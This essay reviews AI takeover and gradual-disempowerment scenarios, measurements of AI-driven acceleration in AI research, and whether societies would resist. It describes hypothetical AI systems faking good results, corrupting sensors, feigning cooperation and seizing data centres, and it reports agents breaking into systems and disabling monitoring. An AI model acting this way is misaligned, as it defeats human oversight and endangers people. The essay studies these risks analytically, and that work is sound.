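The AI systems in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) initially have no secret aim. They try to make results look good to people, as their developers trained them to. In the slow stage, automation spreads through factories, finance and defence until people can judge it only by its results. In one war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones could corrupt the city's communications and make everything appear fine. Engineers respond sensibly with more cameras, audits of the auditors, and penalties for any fraud discovered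 later.

These measures work for a time. But machines come to build and maintain the sensors too, and watchdog systems become able to produce a frightening story about anything, so people stop listening to warnings. In the sudden stage, machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training records with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The systems' goal from the start, to ensure that nobody reported any trouble, links the two stages, because complete control over the reports achieves it better than honest work does.

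Christiano built the story on assumptions he considered fairly unlikely, including a more competent society than he expects, and centred it on a period of about three years. He noted that systems with a hidden goal would probably act sooner. They would only have to prevent people from taking back what the systems controlled, not deceive every sensor.

### Competition as the link

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch attributes the failure to competition between AI systems rather than to the systems themselves. In his "Production Web" scenario, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. Automated firms in mining, construction and robotics trade with one another until they need nothing from outside. Company boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving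 people or merely appeasing them. Competition law offers no remedy because it is based on harm to consumers, and goods are cheaper than ever.

By the time people are certain that the firms' aims threaten their survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run out gradually. The only abrupt event is the discovery that it is too late, and there is no sudden attack. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and with banks that keep up instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way. He calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

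He then speeds the story up. After a month there are five automated trading organisations. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, and in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Delegation lasts for months instead of years, and competition still connects it to the outcome. In another of his stories, two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically, and a single malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. The slow stage in that story is the build-up of mutual threats, and the catastrophe is as sudden as any in this literature, but no AI system takes over or has that goal.

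The Production Web involves misalignment as well as competition. Critch says that the firms' true objectives are opaque products of their training, which means they are at least partly misaligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) says that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are perhaps ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also accepts that competition could make misalignment much harder to handle. This gives competition a smaller role than Critch does, but one large enough for an account in which competition spreads the systems and misalignment causes them to act against people.

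### Disempowerment that feeds on itself

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people granting AI more and more power "in a vicious cycle", and warns that faster failures could come first. The cycle continues because each loss of power makes the next harder to resist. Similarly, a gang taking over a city bribes the police and frightens witnesses, and each success leaves fewer people able to stop it. To resist losing control to AI, people must notice the loss, agree on a response and carry it out. If they rely on AI for analysis, negotiation and enforcement, they may lose all three abilities together.

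The point of no return would then come well before the loss was complete. A bank can be insolvent for months before it collapses on the day its depositors ask for their money. Similarly, the sudden stage could begin when a government tries to use a power it no longer has. The vicious cycle explains why people might not stop the process, but it doesn't show that the process must end in a seizure of power. The decline could also continue smoothly until the loss was complete, as in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, or people could break the cycle early, while they still had the means.

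*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* starts from much more optimistic assumptions. AI improves smoothly, the early systems care somewhat about people, defences stop every attempt at runaway self-improvement, and the Earth is a protected zone. But the essay also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority governs the systems. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, so any lineage that puts expansion first will gain a growing share of resources. Once the solar system's untapped matter is gone, the Earth is an obvious target. The essay estimates that most biological humans will die 10 to 80 years after takeoff, but describes 80 as very unrealistic.

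In this account, the slow stage is selection among AI systems, which leads to the dispossession of people once spare resources run out. Selection alone can produce an abrupt change. Suppose that expansionist minds begin as one part in a million and keep doubling relative to the rest. They make up 0.1 per cent of the total after ten doublings, about 12 per cent after 17, and 89 per cent after 23. If the minds also think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, the last six doublings could take very little time by human standards.

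The argument is in tension with its own assumptions, because defences that can stop every runaway system might also restrain an expansionist lineage. The essay responds that no defence would hold for long against rivals with the resources of whole galaxies. A commenter answered that if people could defend some region of space perfectly, they would survive despite losing the rest of the universe. The essay also allows that well-meaning AI systems could agree on a permanent safeguard, if they did so before selection replaced them.

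### Feigned cooperation as a way to gain power

A sceptic could object to all of this that a capable misaligned system has no reason to gain power slowly and openly, because people react to threats they can see. A long contest would also waste the system's ability to decide and act much faster than a government. It would do better to feign cooperation and strike once, as the argument for waiting implies.

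This is a good objection to scenarios in which AI systems grab power openly, but it is much weaker against Christiano's. A system that feigns cooperation gains power by doing so, because it does its job well and people respond by giving it more work, more access and fewer checks. This power is visible in contracts and budgets, and the system conceals only what it would do with it. A commenter on *What failure looks like* described the second part as the familiar treacherous turn, happening piecemeal across society.

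The objection does succeed against staged accounts in which the system could already take over from inside a laboratory, with what it could steal or build in a few days. Such a system would not need years of delegation, and waiting would expose it to retraining and to rivals. A less powerful system depends more on what people give it. Christiano accepts that this applies to his own story, and says that a fast enough takeoff would bring events closer to the standard picture.

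Training might also teach systems to feign cooperation even if none of them began with a plan. In his 2023 talk, Christiano considered a system that misbehaves in a small way, such as disabling a server, and whose developers then train it not to. The system might learn to behave well, or it might learn that misbehaviour works only when nobody can correct it afterwards. Both lessons would produce the same behaviour during training, and he thought it unclear which one a system would learn. If the danger was real, he expected clear laboratory demonstrations of it and some strange behaviour in ordinary use. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 fit the second expectation.

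Honest systems also earn trust by working well, so growing delegation shows how much control a hostile system could take, but not whether one exists. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore draw one causal chain for delegation and another for catastrophe. They accept that different mechanisms can interact, but see no justification for combining them in a single equation. Evidence that people are handing control to AI supports the slow stage of these accounts, but the sudden stage needs separate evidence that misaligned systems exist and could act together.

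## How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Christiano's story and the fastest version of Critch's both assume very fast progress in AI. Other researchers doubt this assumption, and the dispute is partly about measurable facts. Two essays from April 2025 represent the opposing sides. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a company that automates its own research within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity and the internet did.

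### What limits progress

The AI Futures Project considers research ability the scarce input in AI development. A laboratory has a limited number of people who can think of a good experiment, write the code and interpret the result, and AI could supply more of that ability. On this view, progress speeds up only a little while AI does part of the work, because the remaining human steps limit the pace, and speeds up enormously once AI does all of it.

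*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society. Companies must turn the model into a product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must change. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though this has enormous costs. An AI cannot remove such limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the AI.

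They apply similar reasoning to research. In their view, a laboratory cannot build human-level AI just by training larger language models, because the systems also need feedback from the real world. An AI could rewrite its own training code overnight, but finding out whether it can run an insurance office might take months of handling real claims.

AI might improve itself quickly while the economy takes decades to absorb it. Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of AI as a normal technology mostly on slow adoption. They say a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of this view, so it is hard to test with capability results alone. But they grant that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Data on how much AI speeds up AI research therefore matter to both sides.

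### The joint forecasts of November 2025

Members of the two groups spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise found none. They published their shared forecasts that November in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted. Several of the forecasts concern "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and working unsupervised, but faster and more cheaply. The two groups agreed that:

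- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.
- Until strong AGI existed, automating parts of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so".
- AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

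The AI Futures Project only narrowly agreed that strong AGI might not arrive by the end of 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The forecast about science already looks too cautious. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, was made with AI and appeared in November 2026. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that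 Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of that conjecture, which is in number theory, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

Results in the laboratory sciences are less clear. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that nobody yet knew what the system does, and that one researcher in the field thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designed proteins for five targets, and laboratory tests showed signs of binding to all five. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) explains that specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

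Whether the forecast has failed depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much guidance "independently" allows. Both groups made the forecast, so its failure would not directly favour either. AI has advanced furthest where a computer can check its work in moments, and less far where someone has to run a physical test, such as on a protein. This pattern fits part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But AI research is more like mathematics than biology in this respect, since most of its experiments run on computers.

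### Why shares of the work can mislead

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

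Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, but that AI had not yet made the company's research twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the report.

These figures are compatible because writing code is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 for writing code and 50 for choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 days, which is twice as fast.

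The same arithmetic explains why the AI Futures Project expected most of the acceleration to come late. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast with an AI share of 26 per cent, 10 times as fast with 90 per cent and 100 times as fast with 99 per cent. Automating the last few per cent would therefore add the most speed, but that work may also be the hardest to automate.

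The amount of code written is a particularly poor measure of how much AI speeds up development, because people produce more code when it takes less effort. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers whose AI wrote 90 per cent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have very little value. A better measure would cover the decisions that people still make. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

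Companies can also ask researchers how much faster AI makes them, but people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 trial by METR, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

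Google DeepMind's figures raise the opposite problem, because a steady trend may hide a growing contribution from AI. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

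Both statements could be true. Discoveries get harder as a field matures, so AI may be doing more and more of the work just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu also used "self-improvement" broadly, to include AI helping scientists design and debug its successors. The October index is better evidence about the pace of improvement, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

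### An outside estimate

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central result, that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

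Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the result may not carry over to messier work. Such tasks are also becoming less useful for measuring progress, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

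METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Anthropic's private view was close to METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly reported in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's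 July models had already crossed that threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if the contribution from training computation stays the same, doubling the pace of AI progress requires better methods to contribute more than twice as much. Better methods increase capability by getting more out of each calculation. If methods and computation had each been contributing one unit of progress a year, methods would have to contribute three to raise the total from two to four.

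Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, progress in methods grows with the square root of research labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to her estimate, though such reports are unreliable.

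The estimate of ten depends on how many chips Anthropic used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

With the same chips, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If computing for experiments also triples, it takes only three times as much. After accounting for the growth in computing, Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than 50 per cent of the acceleration.

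METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection is about computing for experiments. AI might still be the reason the company wants the extra chips. A loop that needs ever more chips can run only as fast as factories supply them, whereas r applies to a loop that runs on a fixed number. According to The Decoder, computing power is the only limit on the pace in Anthropic's own scenario of full self-improvement.

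METR's estimate also conflicts with the joint forecast that partial automation would not speed up research dramatically. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as roughly a doubling that is plausibly due to AI, and Cotra thinks the company has already reached that point. If she is right, research sped up much earlier than either group expected, when Claude was leading only about a quarter of the work.

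### From one estimate to a date

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) used METR's estimate to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts within five days. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That speed-up puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the project's most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by November.

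The project's main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher". At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give the following dates for the milestone:

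| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability gain on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

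The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent because they rely heavily on data from one company. Their results are also sensitive to the starting point. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right and AI accounts for only half of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.7.

The project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI moved later, from 2028 to 2030. By April 2026, his median for the full automation of coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Swings of this size suggest that the evidence doesn't determine these dates very precisely.

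Part of the difficulty is choosing which trend to extend. The project's earlier model relied on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this reliance a huge weakness, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any length would.

Christiano, who once defended the gradualist view, has also become more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical.

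### Measurements that would settle the dispute

A laboratory could measure how much AI speeds up research by running a controlled trial. It could randomly assign similar projects to teams using its newest AI and teams using last year's, give every team the same computing power, and compare how much each team improved a model. The laboratory wouldn't have to count code or ask people how productive they feel. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes the smaller request that Anthropic publish the exact question in its staff survey and how long people spent answering it.

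To settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli, companies would have to publish how much computing power they use for experiments, alongside their staff numbers and capability scores. Several companies would have to do this using the same index, because a speed-up at one company may partly reflect how it tests its models.

The most useful thing to measure for the wider dispute is whether the acceleration keeps growing. If research ability is the main limit, AI that doubles the pace of progress this year should raise it further next year. If feedback from the real world is the main limit, the pace should level off even as AI does more of the work. In that case, AI's scores should also keep rising on tasks a computer can check, but much less on tasks whose results take months to arrive.

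To test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about adoption, researchers would instead have to measure how long organisations take to rely on a new ability after it becomes available, and how many decisions they then stop checking. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning of abilities that could transform particular fields. They are also working with the *AI 2027* team on measurements that would distinguish between the futures the two groups describe.

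### What depends on the speed

Fast AI progress leaves less time for gradual decline. If AI surpasses the best researchers in 2027 and everyone else soon afterwards, governments will still be taxing wages and employing human soldiers. A takeover could then come before people lose most of their influence in the ways Kulveit and colleagues describe.

But fast progress also speeds up delegation, because an AI that is much better than last year's gives people more reason to hand it work and competitors more reason to copy them. Anthropic estimates that the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, whereas call-centre employment has fallen by only about 5 per cent in nearly three years. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that both accounts of adoption may be right in different places. A hospital has to buy a product, retrain its staff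 and satisfy regulators. Even if adoption is slow elsewhere, an AI laboratory can start using its own model the day training finishes, and the work it hands over includes building and testing the next model.

Slow progress does not rule out a takeover. A misaligned system that waits until it can win would wait longer, and people might give it more access in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on human control as well as slow progress for safety. They argue that people can keep control of AI systems even without solving alignment, and that keeping control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are wrong, the extra time from slower progress would help people find out and respond only if the system made visible mistakes before it was ready to act.

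## Whether societies would notice and resist

A gradual decline gives people more time to respond than a sudden takeover does, but the time helps only if they use it to put things right. Voters, courts, unions and rival politicians get many chances to correct a gradual decline, and one lasting success is enough. The decline therefore continues only if their efforts fail for years, whereas a sudden takeover needs people to fail only once or act too late.

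A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the gradual views depend on this. Suppose that a society losing influence to AI has some chance each year of reversing the loss for good:

| Chance of correction each year | Chance of no correction in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 10 per cent at first, then a tenth lower each year | 37 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 55 per cent |

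The middle row is closest to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people's means of resistance to weaken as AI replaces them. The calculation treats each year as an independent chance to resist, which is optimistic, because a lobby that blocked a law last year will probably still be there this year. Repeated takeover attempts, by contrast, make it less likely that people will stop them all. A 95 per cent chance of stopping each serious attempt gives only a 36 per cent chance of stopping 20 in a row.

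### Jedlička's objection

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that worsens the danger in their accounts of gradual decline but neglect feedback that checks it. In their scenarios, people watch society slide towards disaster and hardly oppose it. He sees this as technological determinism, the assumption that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt.

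Jedlička expects workers who lose their jobs to organise, and thinks they may do so more effectively than earlier generations because many are highly skilled. He points to hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters. He also thinks "reactance" could turn people against AI systems that watch or direct them. Psychologists use this term for the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat.

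Countries also differ in how they can respond. The European Union's worker protections and welfare systems may help it absorb job losses, the Chinese Communist Party can control both AI and public discussion of it, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' description of the loss of influence as "global and permanent". Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition would put countries that held back at a disadvantage.

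Some of the mechanisms he describes work against resistance. People whose income depends on AI may defend it, and he imagines "AI-loyalists" in conflict with "anti-AI radicals". Affection for AI could strengthen the loyalists. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and relied on them for comfort when separated from their mothers. He expects the future to branch and accepts that some branches may still end in disempowerment.

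Jedlička goes too far when he says that the feedback in both accounts is "exclusively" reinforcing. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and for citizens who resist surveillance, and she asks how to recognise the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". Both accounts include correction but assume that it fails. The better objection is that neither offers much evidence of how often it fails. The threshold model lacks this number too, although its outcome depends on how quickly society repairs the damage.

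### The social singularity

Writers on AI often use "singularity" to mean both a technological breakthrough, such as an intelligence explosion, and the social upheaval it brings. Jedlička separates the two, using "social singularity" for a break in the life of a society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. This break could come years before such AI exists. The response has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone doesn't qualify.

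He compares the power of expectations to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A prediction about AI could have the opposite effect. If enough people believe that AI is about to escape human control, they may stop companies from building it, making the prediction false.

Expectation can also speed up development. After the success of the Manhattan Project convinced governments that science could win wars, they spent heavily on research with military uses. If superhuman AI is expected, investors have a reason to buy shares in the company that may build it, and a government has a reason to want it before its rivals have it. Jedlička allows for both effects and says that the timing and character of a social singularity are hard to predict. This makes the idea hard to test, because people could distinguish a social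 singularity from an ordinary wave of alarm only after seeing its effects.

He concedes that AI systems might attempt a takeover regardless of what the public is debating. He accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a government that suppressed the unrest might strengthen the existing order for decades. His argument therefore counts against a smooth, unopposed decline but hardly at all against a sudden takeover.

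### Why resistance might weaken

Defenders of the gradual views can best reply that resistance works only while the powerful need the people who resist. Screenwriters won contractual limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed their scripts.

People may also see nothing to resist. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, crime falls, petty corruption declines and public services improve. Oversight boards continue to meet, though they need AI to understand the decisions they review. A campaigner would have to persuade people to give up a service that works well because of a loss few of them have felt. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies have needed time and experience to develop "antibodies" against harmful ideas, and that AI could spread new ones too quickly for societies to adapt.

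This reply depends heavily on the order of events. People have little reason to revolt if AI makes most of their lives better, but if it makes many of them poor, they will certainly notice, perhaps while soldiers, police and tax officials are still human. A quiet decline requires people to stay content until they have lost the means to resist. That is awkward for Kulveit and colleagues, because wages in the model they use can collapse before automation is complete. Government payments might keep people content through that period if they were introduced in time.

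### The Luddites and the Swing Riots

Jedlička's main historical cases are two waves of machine-breaking in England. The Luddites were textile workers who attacked machinery in 1811 and 1812. The government sent soldiers against them, and the industry continued to mechanise. Jedlička says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The Luddites are good evidence that people fight technologies that threaten their living, but not that they win. They are also a problem for the opposing view, because the soldiers obeyed. The state's dependence on human soldiers gave people a chance to restrain it but did not guarantee that they could.

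The Swing Riots were much larger. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, quoted in Conversable Economist (2019), count 3,000 riots between the summers of 1830 and 1832, by far the largest unrest in England since 1700. Farm labourers burned down farmhouses, sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", and above all destroyed threshing machines, which did work they had done by hand.

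Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines had caused the riots. Some other local condition might have led to both machines and riots, so they used the share of heavy soil in each parish, which influenced how many machines farmers adopted but which no farmer or rioter could change. They concluded that the machines were an important cause of the unrest. The method works only if soil didn't affect rioting in other ways, such as by making some parishes poorer.

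Their earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports the most relevant result, which is that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed "for decades thereafter" in the areas affected by the riots. The rioters, who were poor and mostly had no vote, changed the course of a technology. But the working paper's publisher warns that papers in its series are often preliminary. The slowdown was also local, so farmers elsewhere could keep buying the machines, which eventually became standard.

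Caprettini and Voth also found less rioting where labourers could get other work. This supports Jedlička's view if AI leaves people without other work, but it supports Kulveit and colleagues' view if payments or new jobs reduce the harm, because people may then not protest as they lose their influence.

Even a delay could matter if it came early enough. Jedlička describes Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict between railway companies over the distance between the rails. Such choices are hard to reverse once companies have built around them. A country would find it far easier to require human judges in 2027, before its courts depended on AI, than to bring them back in 2047.

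### Awareness, action and effect in 2026

A society can notice a danger and act on it without changing the outcome. In 2026 many people were aware of the risks of AI and a fair amount was being done about them, but there was little sign yet that this had affected the pace of AI development or how much people relied on it.

On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. He also thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. His post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), while a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Fortune concludes that the audience had changed more than the argument. Hiscott and Hendrycks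 (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, add that the heads of leading AI companies increased the attention by calling for a slowdown themselves.

Two weeks later, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, asked Americans about the speed of AI development in their country. It interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very"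 important for the government to keep AI under human control.

These answers are strong evidence that people are concerned, but weaker evidence of what they would give up. Respondents could call several aims important at once, and about half called promoting innovation important too. The poll also cannot show that Coxon changed anyone's mind, because it came too soon after his resignation and there was no earlier poll to compare it with. In a separate September survey, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

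It isn't clear how this concern would become policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. A party could still win votes by taking up the issue, since neither has a clear lead on it.

Some people had acted before the resignation. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports nationwide protests against data centres in July. Opponents can find and obstruct a data centre, as they could a threshing machine, but a company that loses one site can build on another. Several states have also passed laws on advanced AI, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The accord's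 effect depends on what the companies do differently afterwards.

California took the most forceful legal step on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public of only 27. If this allegation is true, the public cannot judge the problem from companies' voluntary disclosures.

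California wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, make it surrender profits, and fine the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, $2,500 each for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more than the fines. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

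By the time California sued, OpenAI had already begun to isolate its tests better, restrict their internet access and add monitoring. The break-in, rather than the lawsuit, led to these narrow changes. In October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to disable monitoring, so some gaps had either remained despite the new measures or gone unnoticed until then.

Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, note that a statement criticising the company's risk-taking had appeared the day before and now has over 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Their own organisation led the statement. In September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) had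 described the companies as going "full speed ahead" even while they asked for regulation or a global pause. However, three months is a short time for a political response. The Swing Riots would also have looked like a failure if judged only by how many machines were still running that winter.

### What would change each side's mind

Researchers could test the gradual views by collecting attempts at correction and recording how they ended. The most useful cases would be those where people took back a power from AI even though it was cheaper or better at the task. One example would be a city that let AI decide who gets public housing, restored human officials after residents found they could no longer challenge the decisions, and still had humans deciding ten years later. If such reversals remained as common in highly automated sectors as elsewhere, Kulveit and colleagues would have much less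 reason to expect resistance to weaken. Their case would be much stronger if unions kept losing strikes where AI could do the work but kept winning them elsewhere.

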